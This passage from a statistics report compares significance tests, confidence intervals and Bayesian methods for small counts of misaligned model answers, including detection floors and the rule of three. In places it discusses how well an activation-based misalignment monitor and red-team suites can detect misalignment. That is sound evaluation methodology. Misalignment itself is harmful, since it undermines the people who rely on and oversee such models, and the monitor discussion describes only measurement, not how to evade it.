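A filter might leave 2 misaligned answers of 100 in one arm and 0 of 300 in the other. The pooled rate is 0.5%, the standard error is 0.81 percentage points, and the difference is 2 points, so z is 2.46 and the p-value is 0.014. The z-test overstates the evidence here. If the arms do not differ, each misaligned answer has about a one-in-four chance of falling in the smaller arm, which has a quarter of the answers, so both fall there about one time in sixteen. Fisher's exact test does this calculation without a normal approximation and gives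 a p-value of 0.062.

The errors of the two z formulas do not even go in a consistent direction:

| Result | Pooled p | Unpooled p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 300 against 0 of 300 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.12 |
| 2 of 100 against 0 of 300 | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| 4 of 300 against 0 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.044 | 1.00 |

For 2 of 100 against 0 of 300, the pooled p-value is a tenth of the unpooled one. For 4 of 300 against 0 of 10, the pooled p-value is sixteen times as large as the unpooled one. When the arms are unequal, readers therefore need to know whether a paper's z-test was pooled.

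### The pooled test's false-positive rate

For two arms of 300, we can calculate exactly how badly the test performs, which a violated rule of thumb doesn't show. We choose a true rate shared by both arms, list every possible pair of counts, and add up the binomial probabilities of the pairs for which z is beyond ±1.96. The sum is the test's actual false-positive rate, which should be 5%.

| True rate in both arms | Expected misaligned answers per arm | False-positive rate |
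|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.6% |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | 4.6% |
| 2% | 6 | 4.9% |
| 3% | 9 | 5.1% |

The test's false-positive rate exceeds 5% by at most 0.1 percentage points at any of these misalignment rates, and it is far below 5% at the lowest ones. The rule about expected counts of 5 is therefore stricter than necessary for equal arms of this size. This agrees with D'Agostino and colleagues (1988), who argued in *The Appropriateness of Some Common Procedures* that the uncorrected chi-squared test is robust even in small samples, with actual significance levels usually close to or below the nominal level. They encouraged using it instead of Fisher's test, which they considered extremely conservative.

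The rejection rates in the table are low partly because the test cannot reject when an experiment has three or fewer misaligned answers in total. Even the most lopsided split then gives a p-value of at least 0.08. With four in total, the test rejects only when all four fall in the same arm, which happens by chance 12.4% of the time. The rate differs for other totals (it is 1.5% for seven, for example), and the average over all totals stays near or below 5%.

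Someone with a result of 4 against 0 can therefore cite two different error rates. The pooled test gives a false positive in 4.6% of all experiments with true rates of 1%, but in 12.4% of those that produce four misaligned answers in total. Supporters of the pooled test and supporters of Fisher's test disagree mainly about which figure to use. For a laboratory that wants to limit how often it raises a false alarm, the first figure is the relevant one. The drawback is that, at a true rate of 1%, about three quarters of the false positives are results with four or more misaligned answers in one arm and none in the other, as in the running example.

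The test is less reliable when the arms are unequal, though not as unreliable as the p-value of 0.014 suggests. With arms of 100 and 300 and a true rate of 1% in both, the overall false-positive rate is 3.4%. But virtually all of these errors make the smaller arm look worse, whereas a balanced test would have a false-positive rate of at most 2.5% in each direction. Two misaligned answers in the smaller arm are significant if the larger arm has none, while the larger arm needs twelve if the smaller has none. If fine-tuning has damaged a model's fluency and the filter has shrunk its arm, the test is biased towards finding that fine-tuning also made the model misaligned.

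Severely unequal arm sizes also push the overall false-positive rate above 5%. With arms of 300 and 10 answers and a true misalignment rate of 1% in both, the false-positive rate is about 8%, because one misaligned answer in the smaller arm is significant whenever the larger arm has four or fewer.

### What the coverage simulations tested

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) base their argument against large-sample methods on simulations of coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value.

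The basic experiment used 100 true accuracies drawn at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each accuracy, it simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 evaluations in total. The whole experiment was repeated with five random seeds. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, an alternative designed for proportions, and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even at small sizes.

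The 92.5% figure concerns an interval for one model. Similarly, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wald intervals for single proportions often had coverage of around 92.5% with fewer than 50 observations, even for true values between 0.5 and 0.7, where the bell curve should fit best.

In a separate experiment, Bowyer and colleagues compared two independent models, again with accuracies drawn evenly from the whole range. The unpooled interval for the difference had coverage far below the target when the number of questions was small. In further runs, they fixed one model's accuracy at values up to 95% and set the other's equal to it or lower, so the rarest outcome still had a probability of 5%.

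None of these simulations evaluated the pooled test. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a test rejects exactly when the interval excludes zero, so tests and intervals are equally unreliable in small samples. This equivalence holds for the unpooled z-test and the Wald interval, which share a standard error, but not for the pooled test, which uses a different one. Statisticians often treat tests and intervals separately. For example, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) review only intervals for comparing two proportions and refer readers to another paper for tests.

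*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites Bowyer and colleagues' paper as showing that these intervals are unreliable for "a few hundred items or fewer". That matches the paper's title, but its simulations stop at 100. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a size above which the approximation is safe, because that depends on the setting. They argue that one may as well always use the more robust methods, which are just as easy to apply and no worse in large samples.

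An exact calculation for two arms of 300 shows that their conclusion about intervals holds for the arms in this field. If both true rates are 1%, the Wald interval contains the true difference of zero in 95.4% of experiments. As long as the two arms have no more than 30 misaligned answers in total, the interval excludes zero in exactly the cases where the pooled test rejects. But if the true rates are 1% and 0%, the interval contains the true difference in only 80% of experiments. In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies below the true difference. When the first arm has no misaligned answers, which happens 5% of the time, the interval has zero width. When it has one, which happens 15% of the time, the upper limit is 0.99%, just below the true difference of 1 percentage point.

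The same formula can work for testing whether two rates differ but fail for estimating the size of the difference. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of paired comparisons, where large-sample intervals performed about as well as Bayesian ones when the two accuracies were equal, but worse as the difference between the accuracies grew.

*Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000) repairs the interval by adding two successes and two failures to the data before applying the usual formula. Each of the two arms gets one imaginary misaligned answer and one imaginary harmless one. An arm with 0 of 300 becomes 1 of 302, so it contributes some variance. With true rates of 1% and 0%, the adjustment raises coverage from 80% to 95%.

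In the running example, the adjusted interval is −0.3% to 2.9%, which includes zero even though the pooled test gives a p-value of 0.045. A researcher who plans to report both should decide before seeing the data which one to use to judge whether the arms differ.

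## Exact and Bayesian comparisons of small counts

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test, which dates from the 1930s, needs no bell curve. In the running example, 4 of the 600 answers are misaligned, all in the first arm. If both arms have the same true rate, every set of 4 answers is equally likely to be the misaligned set. The chance that all 4 fall in the first arm is therefore

C(300, 4) / C(600, 4) = (300 · 299 · 298 · 297) / (600 · 599 · 598 · 597) = 0.062.

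The unknown rate p does not appear in this formula. It drops out because the calculation takes the total of 4 as given and considers only how the 4 could split between the arms. Statisticians call this conditioning on the total. Five splits are possible:

| Misaligned answers in first and second arm | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 6.2% |
| 3 and 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 and 2 | 37.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 25.0% |
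| 0 and 4 | 6.2% |

The two-sided p-value adds the two extreme splits and comes to 0.124. No split of 4 events can give a p-value below 0.05.

With unequal arms, the two-sided test has two versions. The Fisher-Irwin version adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one, while the central version doubles the one-sided p-value. For 2 misaligned answers of 100 against 0 of 300, the first gives 0.062 and the second 0.124. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, recommend the central version because researchers nearly always want to know which arm is worse, not only whether the arms differ. They also warn that the default routines in R and SAS take the p-value from the Fisher-Irwin version and the confidence interval from the central one, so the same output can show a p-value below 0.05 and an interval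 that includes "no difference".

### The six-events rule

When two equal arms are large, each misaligned answer is like a coin toss that decides which arm it falls in. The chance that k of them all land in the same arm is 2 · (1/2)^k, which is 0.125 for four, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. So if one arm has no misaligned answers, the other needs at least six for Fisher's p-value to fall below 0.05. The size of the arms hardly matters:

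| Split | 30 answers per arm | 300 per arm | 30,000 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

If one arm has no misaligned answers, five in the other are enough for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test only if each arm has 24 answers or fewer. With 300 answers per arm, the worse arm needs eight misaligned answers if the cleaner arm has one, and ten if it has two.

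The rule applies only to arms of equal size. If a filter leaves 100 answers in one arm and 300 in the other, three misaligned answers in the smaller arm are significant against none in the larger. With none in the smaller arm, it takes 13 in the larger arm to reach significance, using the central version.

### The dispute over conditioning

The usual complaint about Fisher's test is that it treats the total number of misaligned answers as fixed, when the experimenter fixed only the number of answers per arm. If an experiment with 300 answers per arm were repeated, it might produce two misaligned answers or nine. Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate below 5% for each possible total, and because a small total can be split between the arms in only a few ways, the rate usually ends up far below 5%. For two arms of 300 answers with true misalignment rates of 1%, the false-positive rate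 is 1.2% with Fisher's test and 4.6% with the pooled z-test.

That caution reduces power. If the true rates are 1.33% and 0%, requiring six events instead of four cuts the chance of detecting the difference from 57% to 21%.

The argument for conditioning on the total is that it carries almost no information about which arm is worse. Four misaligned answers in 600 are equally compatible with a bad first arm and a bad second one. The statistician Frank Yates defended conditioning on these grounds, and Fay and Hunsberger note that most discussants of his paper agreed, including George Barnard, who had first proposed the alternative. Yates also thought that critics who complained about power gave too much importance to the 0.05 threshold. If researchers report the p-value itself, it matters less that a test cannot produce one close to 0.05.

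Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, accept that conditioning loses very little information, and blame the small number of outcomes that remain possible. For their example of 1 success in 10 under one treatment and 5 in 10 under another, six methods gave p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. Conditioning reduces the possible results in that example from 121 to 7. In this report's running example, it reduces the possible pairs of counts from 90,601 to 5.

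There is some disagreement about how much information is lost. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* puts the loss as high as 26%. The two positions are compatible if the loss depends on the true difference between the rates. Choi and colleagues cite work in which the loss is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

They prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the observed counts. For 4 against 0, the data are 16 times as probable under the best-fitting separate rates as under the best-fitting common rate. If an editor insists on a p-value, they suggest converting the ratio with a chi-squared approximation, which gives 0.018 here. That conversion looks unreliable for counts near zero. It would make even 3 against 0 significant, and it would produce false positives in almost 9% of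 experiments with 300 samples and a true rate of 1% in each arm.

### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

An unconditional exact test keeps all 90,601 pairs of counts. The researcher ranks the pairs by how strongly they suggest a difference, then adds up the binomial probabilities of all pairs ranked at least as high as the observed one. The sum depends on the unknown common rate p, so the researcher computes it for every p from 0 to 1 and takes the largest value as the p-value. The sum at the true p cannot exceed this maximum, so the false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level.

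Different rankings give different tests. "Barnard's test" often means the version that ranks pairs by the pooled z. Barnard also devised a ranking that adds pairs one at a time, which Fay and Hunsberger describe as powerful on average but slow to compute. For the running example, the pooled-z version gives a p-value of 0.046, with the worst case at a common rate of about 1%. The ordinary z-test gave 0.045, so its bell curve approximated an exact test well in this case.

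Boschloo's test ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-values. Its own p-value is never higher than Fisher's, so it is at least as powerful. In the running example, it lowers the p-value only from 0.124 to about 0.11, partly because of how it ranks the pairs. A result of 6 against 1 has a Fisher p-value of 0.123, slightly below that of 4 against 0, so Boschloo's sum includes it. Barnard's sum leaves it out because its pooled z is 1.90, below the observed 2.01. At a common rate of 1%, Boschloo's sum is 0.065 and Barnard's is 0.046, and most of the gap comes from this one result.

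The rest of Boschloo's disadvantage comes from the search for the worst case. The sum peaks at 0.11 when the common rate is near 50%, which is far too high a rate for two arms with 4 misaligned answers in 600. An adjustment by Berger and Boos searches only within a confidence interval for the common rate, then adds the small chance that the interval misses the true rate. This lowers the p-value to between 0.07 and 0.08, depending on the confidence level.

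The mid-p-value is a simple compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split. It reduces Fisher's 0.124 to 0.062 and lowers the threshold in the six-events rule to five. It does not guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the nominal level, but the rate rarely exceeds that level by much. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and common rate, in which the false-positive rate was typically at or below 5% in 90 to 95% of cases.

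| Test | p-value for 4 against 0 | Events needed against 0 | False-positive rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled z | 0.045 | 4 | 4.6% |
| Barnard, ranked by pooled z | 0.046 | 4 | 4.6% |
| Fisher, mid-p | 0.062 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Boschloo, unadjusted | 0.11 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Fisher | 0.124 | 6 | 1.2% |

Fay and Hunsberger suggest Fisher's test for quick calculations, an unconditional test for more power, and the mid-p-value when a strict guarantee is not vital. When two arms of equal size both have rates near zero, the choice of unconditional test seems to matter more than their advice implies, because Boschloo's test without the adjustment recovers almost none of the power lost by Fisher's test.

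### Intervals for one rate

A p-value gives no idea of how large a misalignment rate might be. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate p̂, where the standard error is calculated from p and not from p̂. Solving for p gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval is 0.52% to 3.38% for 4 of 300 and 0% to 1.26% for 0 of 300, so it no longer has zero width when the count is zero.

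The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 4 or more misaligned answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 4 or fewer would. For x events in n answers, the limits are quantiles of beta distributions (a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1):

- lower limit: the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
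- upper limit: the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The results are 0.36% to 3.38% for 4 of 300 and 0% to 1.22% for 0 of 300.

Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, and usually more often. Wilson intervals have no such guarantee, but *FRCI* (2026), which describes an R package for confidence intervals, cites Agresti and Coull's finding that their coverage is typically closer to 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also recommends Wilson, describing Clopper-Pearson intervals as too wide. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider on average, but slightly narrower when the count is zero. With 300 answers, the two methods differ so little that the guarantee seems worth having for a safety claim about a single model.

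### Intervals for the difference

The Wilson intervals for the two arms overlap between 0.52% and 1.26%. An overlap does not settle whether the rates differ, because it would be an unlikely coincidence for one rate to be near the bottom of its interval and the other near the top. Newcombe's interval allows for this by combining the distances to the limits as a square root of a sum of squares. If the arms have measured rates p̂₁ and p̂₂ and Wilson limits l₁, u₁ and l₂, u₂, then

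- lower limit: (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √( (p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)² )
- upper limit: (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √( (u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)² )

In the running example, the lower limit is 1.33 − √(0.81² + 1.26²), or −0.17 percentage points, and the upper limit is 3.38 points. The 1.26 term comes from the arm with no misaligned answers, which added nothing to the width of the Wald interval.

The formula for the Agresti-Caffo interval, with its two imaginary answers in each arm, is

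p̃₁ − p̃₂ ± 1.96 · √( p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/(m + 2) + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/(n + 2) ), where p̃₁ = (a + 1)/(m + 2) and p̃₂ = (b + 1)/(n + 2).

With 5 of 302 and 1 of 302, the interval is −0.25 to 2.90 points.

Fay and Hunsberger describe a third option, the melded interval, which combines the Clopper-Pearson limits of the two arms. It includes zero exactly when the central version of Fisher's test does not reject equal rates. Here it runs from about −0.30 to 3.38 points.

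All three intervals include zero, but their upper limits differ by half a percentage point. The Agresti-Caffo interval is symmetric about its adjusted estimate, even though the uncertainty of a small count is lopsided. If the worst plausible increase in misalignment matters most, Newcombe's interval is the more cautious choice.

According to *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023), Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and found that his own performed well. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) compared three methods, and Newcombe's had the coverage closest to nominal at 68 to 90% of the pairs of rates, depending on the design. That advantage applied away from the extremes, so it is weak evidence about rates near zero. An exact calculation for two arms of 300 is more relevant. If both true rates are 1%, the Newcombe interval contains the true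 difference 97% of the time and the Agresti-Caffo interval about 99%. If the true rates are 1% and 0%, Newcombe's contains it 99.6% of the time and Agresti-Caffo's 95%. Both intervals are acceptable, and which is closer to 95% depends on the true rates.

The choice of method matters less with ordinary rates. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* applied five methods to 216 results from antibiotic trials and counted how often each showed that a drug was not unacceptably worse than its comparator. The count was 170 for the Wald interval, 169 for Agresti-Caffo and 165 for Newcombe.

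### Bayesian comparison with beta priors

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one arm's true rate is higher than the other's, which is often what people want from a p-value. It starts with a prior, a distribution over possible rates before seeing any answers. A beta prior is convenient because updating it only takes addition. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and x of n answers are misaligned, the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, is Beta(α + x, β + n − x).

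The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The posteriors in the running example are then Beta(5, 297) and Beta(1, 301). The chance that the second arm's rate exceeds some value t is (1 − t)^301, and averaging this over the first arm's posterior gives

(297 · 298 · 299 · 300 · 301) / (598 · 599 · 600 · 601 · 602) = 0.031.

The probability that the first arm's rate is higher is 0.969. The remaining 0.031 equals the one-sided Fisher p-value for 5 of 301 against 0 of 301. In effect, the uniform priors add one event to the arm that already had four.

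Fisher's original p-value also has a Bayesian counterpart. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham, who showed that the test matches an analysis with deliberately pessimistic priors. Here, those priors add one imaginary misaligned answer to the arm that had none and one imaginary harmless answer to the other. The probability that the arm with observed misaligned answers is worse is then 0.938, or one minus the one-sided Fisher p-value.

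The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common default and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It raises the probability from 0.969 to 0.985, which halves the remaining doubt from 3.1% to 1.5%. With uniform priors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 3.1 points and includes zero, but with Jeffreys priors its lower limit is about +0.1 points, so it excludes zero.

The prior almost entirely determines the upper limit on the ratio of the two rates, because a count of zero can't show how close to zero a rate is. With uniform priors, the first arm's rate is between 0.9 and 200 times the second's. With Jeffreys priors, it is between 1.2 and nearly 9,000 times the second's.

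The uniform prior has little effect on the direction of the comparison, although it is arguably unrealistic for misalignment because it gives a 50% chance that a model misbehaves in more than half its answers. A Beta(1, 99) prior, with an average rate of 1%, also gives a probability of 0.969. Near zero, the result depends mainly on the prior's first parameter, which works like a number of imaginary misaligned answers. The second parameter adds imaginary harmless answers, which make little difference beside 300 real ones.

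The second parameter matters a great deal when the question is whether the rates are equal. The priors above all give zero probability to exact equality. If the researcher instead compares "one common rate" with "two separate rates", the 4 against 0 result favours a common rate by about 9 to 1 with uniform priors, but favours separate rates by about 4 to 1 with Beta(1, 99) priors. Under uniform priors, two separate rates would typically differ by tens of percentage points, so a gap of only 1.33 points counts as evidence for a common rate. A researcher testing equality this way therefore needs a prior suited to rare events, and should publish the result for several priors.

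### The recommendations and software of Bowyer and colleagues

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For two independent models, they recommend Bayesian intervals for the difference or the odds ratio. They consider Newcombe's interval a better frequentist method than the Wald interval but harder to implement, and note that standard libraries lack it. This objection seems weak, because the interval takes one line of arithmetic once the Wilson limits are known.

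A Python library called bayes_evals is available, along with short code examples. The single-model example computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals with the SciPy library. The two-model example draws 2,000 random values from each model's posterior, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. It can also estimate the probability that one model's rate is higher from the share of pairs in which that model's value is larger.

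That example uses one sample size N for both models, so it needs a separate N for each if filtering has left them with different numbers of samples. It also uses only 2,000 draws, which is rather few for a borderline result. With uniform priors, 3.1% of the differences in the running example should be negative, and the 95% interval includes zero only if more than about 2.5% of the draws are negative. With 2,000 draws, roughly one run in fifteen would by chance give an interval that excludes zero. Using 100,000 draws takes only a moment and removes the problem.

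Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout so that the data determine the error bars. They also ran simulations with true accuracies drawn from distributions that did not match this prior, including distributions for models expected to do very well or very badly. The Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the large-sample intervals did.

### Which method for which question

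Barnard's test ranked by the pooled z is a good default for limiting how often a laboratory raises false alarms over many comparisons. It has a guaranteed error rate and, with equal arms of this size, nearly the same power as the z-test. Fisher's test is the better choice if the aim is to judge one result given the number of events that occurred, or if a false alarm would have serious consequences.

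An interval is more useful when the size of a change matters. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are suitable for a single model's rate, and Newcombe's interval is suitable for the difference between two rates. For choosing which of two models to deploy, the most direct answer is the Bayesian probability that one has a lower misalignment rate than the other, provided that the prior is reported with it. All of these methods treat the answers as independent, so they are unsuitable when both arms answered the same prompts. McNemar's test is the usual choice in that case.

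When each arm has 300 answers and the second arm has none that are misaligned, the methods disagree only for a narrow range of misaligned-answer counts in the first arm. The table shows whether each method separates the arms. Depending on the method, this means a two-sided p-value below 0.05, a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero, or a probability above 0.975 that the first arm is worse.

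| Method | 3 against 0 | 4 against 0 | 5 against 0 | 6 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled z, Barnard | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys priors | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mid-p, Newcombe | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fisher, unadjusted Boschloo, Agresti-Caffo | no | no | no | yes |

The methods also disagree when the second arm has one misaligned answer. At 7 against 1, the z-test and Newcombe's interval detect a difference between the arms, but Fisher's test and the Agresti-Caffo interval do not. At 8 against 1, all four detect one.

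## Detection floors set by sample size

Significance tests and intervals describe answers that an experiment has already produced. Before running it, a researcher wants to know how small a rate or difference the experiment could reveal. Researchers often call this limit a floor, but they use the word for three different quantities:

- The smallest nonzero rate a sample can show is one misaligned answer in n, or 1/n.
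- The zero-count bound is the highest true rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen no misaligned answers.
- The detection floor is the smallest true rate or difference that the evaluation would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

The table gives all three for several sample sizes. The detection floors hold for two arms of equal size, with a true rate of zero in the comparison arm and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

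| Answers per arm | 72 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest nonzero rate | 1.4% | 0.33% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Zero-count bound (95%, one-sided) | 4.1% | 0.99% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Detection floor, pooled z-test | 7.5% | 1.8% | 0.55% | 0.18% |
| Detection floor, Fisher's test | 10.8% | 2.6% | 0.79% | 0.26% |

All four detection floors are inversely proportional to the sample size n, at roughly 1/n, 3/n, 5.5/n and 8/n. Quoting 1/n as an experiment's limit therefore makes the experiment look up to eight times as sensitive as it is.

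### A noise floor of 1.4%

Nghiem and colleagues tracked misalignment during fine-tuning by asking each saved version of a model 72 questions, with one answer per question. They label a version dangerous if its misalignment rate is above 6%, which they describe as between a noise floor of about 1.4% "under a binomial null" and the onset of noticeable misalignment at about 8%.

The paper does not give the formula for its noise floor, but it could be one answer in 72 (1.39%) or the standard error at a true rate of 1/72 (also about 1.4%). The two nearly match because the standard error of a rare rate is close to 1/n when one event is expected. Either way, the floor is the size of a single answer. A model with a true rate of 1/72 would still exceed it, by giving two or more misaligned answers, in 26% of evaluations.

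A version with no misaligned answers out of 72 could still have a true rate as high as 4.1%. To exceed the 6% threshold, a version must give at least five misaligned answers, and its true rate must be about 9.2% for the chance of that to reach 80%. At a true rate of 8%, it would exceed the threshold 69% of the time.

The threshold protects well against false alarms, because a model with a true rate of 1/72 would cross it in only 0.3% of evaluations. Labels near the threshold are noisy, though, and Nghiem and colleagues use them as the correct answers when testing a monitor based on the model's internal activations. In one test, the monitor missed six dangerous versions, all with measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, which would correspond to four misaligned answers out of 66 and six out of 72. Sampling noise in the labels could explain some of these misses as easily as a fault in the monitor.

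### Detection limits in chemistry

Analytical chemists had the same trouble with the word "limit". In a 1968 paper on measuring radioactivity, Lloyd Currie noted that the literature defined the detection limit in many incompatible ways, and he proposed separate terms. The critical level is the smallest measured signal that counts as a detection. The detection limit is the smallest true signal that will usually produce a measurement at or above the critical level.

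With 300 answers per arm and none misaligned in the comparison arm, Fisher's test is significant only if the other arm has at least six misaligned answers, so the critical level is an observed rate of 2%. A model with a true rate of 2% would reach that level only 56% of the time. The detection limit, which is the true rate at which the test would be significant 80% of the time, is 2.6%.

Currie also defined a determination limit, above which a measurement is precise enough to be useful as a number, and set it where the relative standard deviation is 10%. With 300 answers, a misalignment rate would have to be at least 25% to meet that standard, so an experiment can detect rates that are much too low for it to measure precisely.

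### The rule of three

The usual zero-count bound comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* for the point that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

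(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. If a coherence filter leaves only 150 of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.

The two-sided exact interval has a higher upper limit, 1.22%, because it uses 0.025 in place of 0.05. The one-sided bound suits a claim that a rate is below some value. The two-sided limit is more consistent when the same table reports two-sided intervals for arms with misaligned answers.

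Safety evaluations often check the same answers for several behaviours, and the rule then needs a correction. If none of M behaviours appears in n answers, ln(M/0.05)/n bounds all of their rates at once. With 300 answers, this bound is 1.8% for 10 behaviours and 2.5% for 100. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the behaviours that did not appear makes the bound too low, because the same data determined which behaviours to count. They also prove that no bound valid for every set of true rates can be of smaller order than ln(K/0.05)/n, where K is the number of unseen behaviours.

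### Why bootstrap intervals collapse

Resampling 300 harmless answers can only produce harmless answers, so every resampled rate is zero and the bootstrap interval is [0, 0], no matter how many resamples are run.

The interval is too narrow even when a few events are present:

| Observed | Bootstrap interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 1 of 300 | 0% to 1.0% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
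| 4 of 300 | 0.33% to 2.7% | 0.36% to 3.4% |

When one arm has 4 misaligned answers and the other has none, the arm with none adds nothing to the width of the bootstrap interval for the difference, as with the Wald interval. The bootstrap interval is therefore 0.33 to 2.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. If neither arm has any misaligned answers, the interval is [0, 0], which could be misread as proof that the two models are identical.

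The bootstrap can also give a zero-width interval when it resamples larger units, such as whole training runs. Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning began, and it never raised an alarm. They resampled the nine training runs and reported a false-positive rate of 0%, with an interval of 0% to 0%. By the same zero-count formula, nine runs without a false alarm are compatible with false alarms in up to 28% of runs. For single answers, an exact or Wilson interval avoids the problem, and a chart can show the zero-count bound in place of the bootstrap's invisible error bar.

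### Detecting a difference from zero

To find the detection floor, a researcher first finds the smallest significant count and then the true rate that usually produces it. Against an arm with a true rate of zero, that count is four for the pooled z-test and six for Fisher's test. The binomial formula gives the chance of reaching each count with 300 answers:

| True rate | Expected misaligned answers | Power, pooled z-test | Power, Fisher's test |
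|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3 | 35% | 8% |
| 1.8% | 5.4 | 79% | 45% |
| 2% | 6 | 85% | 56% |
| 2.6% | 7.8 | 95% | 79% |
| 3% | 9 | 98% | 89% |

For 80% power, the worse arm must average about 5.5 misaligned answers with the z-test, or 7.9 with Fisher's test. Dividing by 300 gives the detection floors of 1.8% and 2.6%.

If a defence completely eliminated a 1% misalignment rate, 65% of experiments using the z-test and 92% using Fisher's test would still produce no significant result. Fisher's test is significant only when the measured rate without the defence is at least 2%, so whenever an experiment detected the improvement with Fisher's test, the measured improvement would be at least twice the true one. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published effects near the detection floor will be too large.

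### Detecting a difference from a nonzero baseline

When both arms have nonzero rates, both counts vary, and the floor is higher. The difference must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of answers per arm gives

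n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With 300 answers per arm and a baseline rate of 1%, the other arm's true rate must be about 4.8% for the difference to be detected reliably. That figure uses a normal approximation; exact calculation gives 4.6% for the pooled z-test and 5.0% for Fisher's test. A tripling of the misalignment rate, from 1% to 3%, would usually go undetected.

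Smaller differences need far more answers:

| True rates | Answers per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

Doubling the sample halves the detection floor when the comparison arm is at zero. When the baseline is well above zero and the difference is small, halving the floor takes four times as many answers.

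Power calculations are most useful before an experiment, when they are done for a difference large enough to matter. Power calculated afterwards from the observed rates mostly restates the p-value.

### The red-team audit

Laboratories often cite the results of red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as evidence of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the statistical power of eight published evaluation suites, meaning their chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). Two widely cited suites of adversarial prompts, HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520 prompts), had 18.7% and 22.6% power. A two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts per arm to reach 80% power.

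The power figures match a one-sided test, which can detect a change in only one direction and needs just 3,679 prompts per arm. With a two-sided test, power would be about 47% for 2,100 prompts and below 10% for 250. The suites are therefore even further from the two-sided target than the quoted range suggests.

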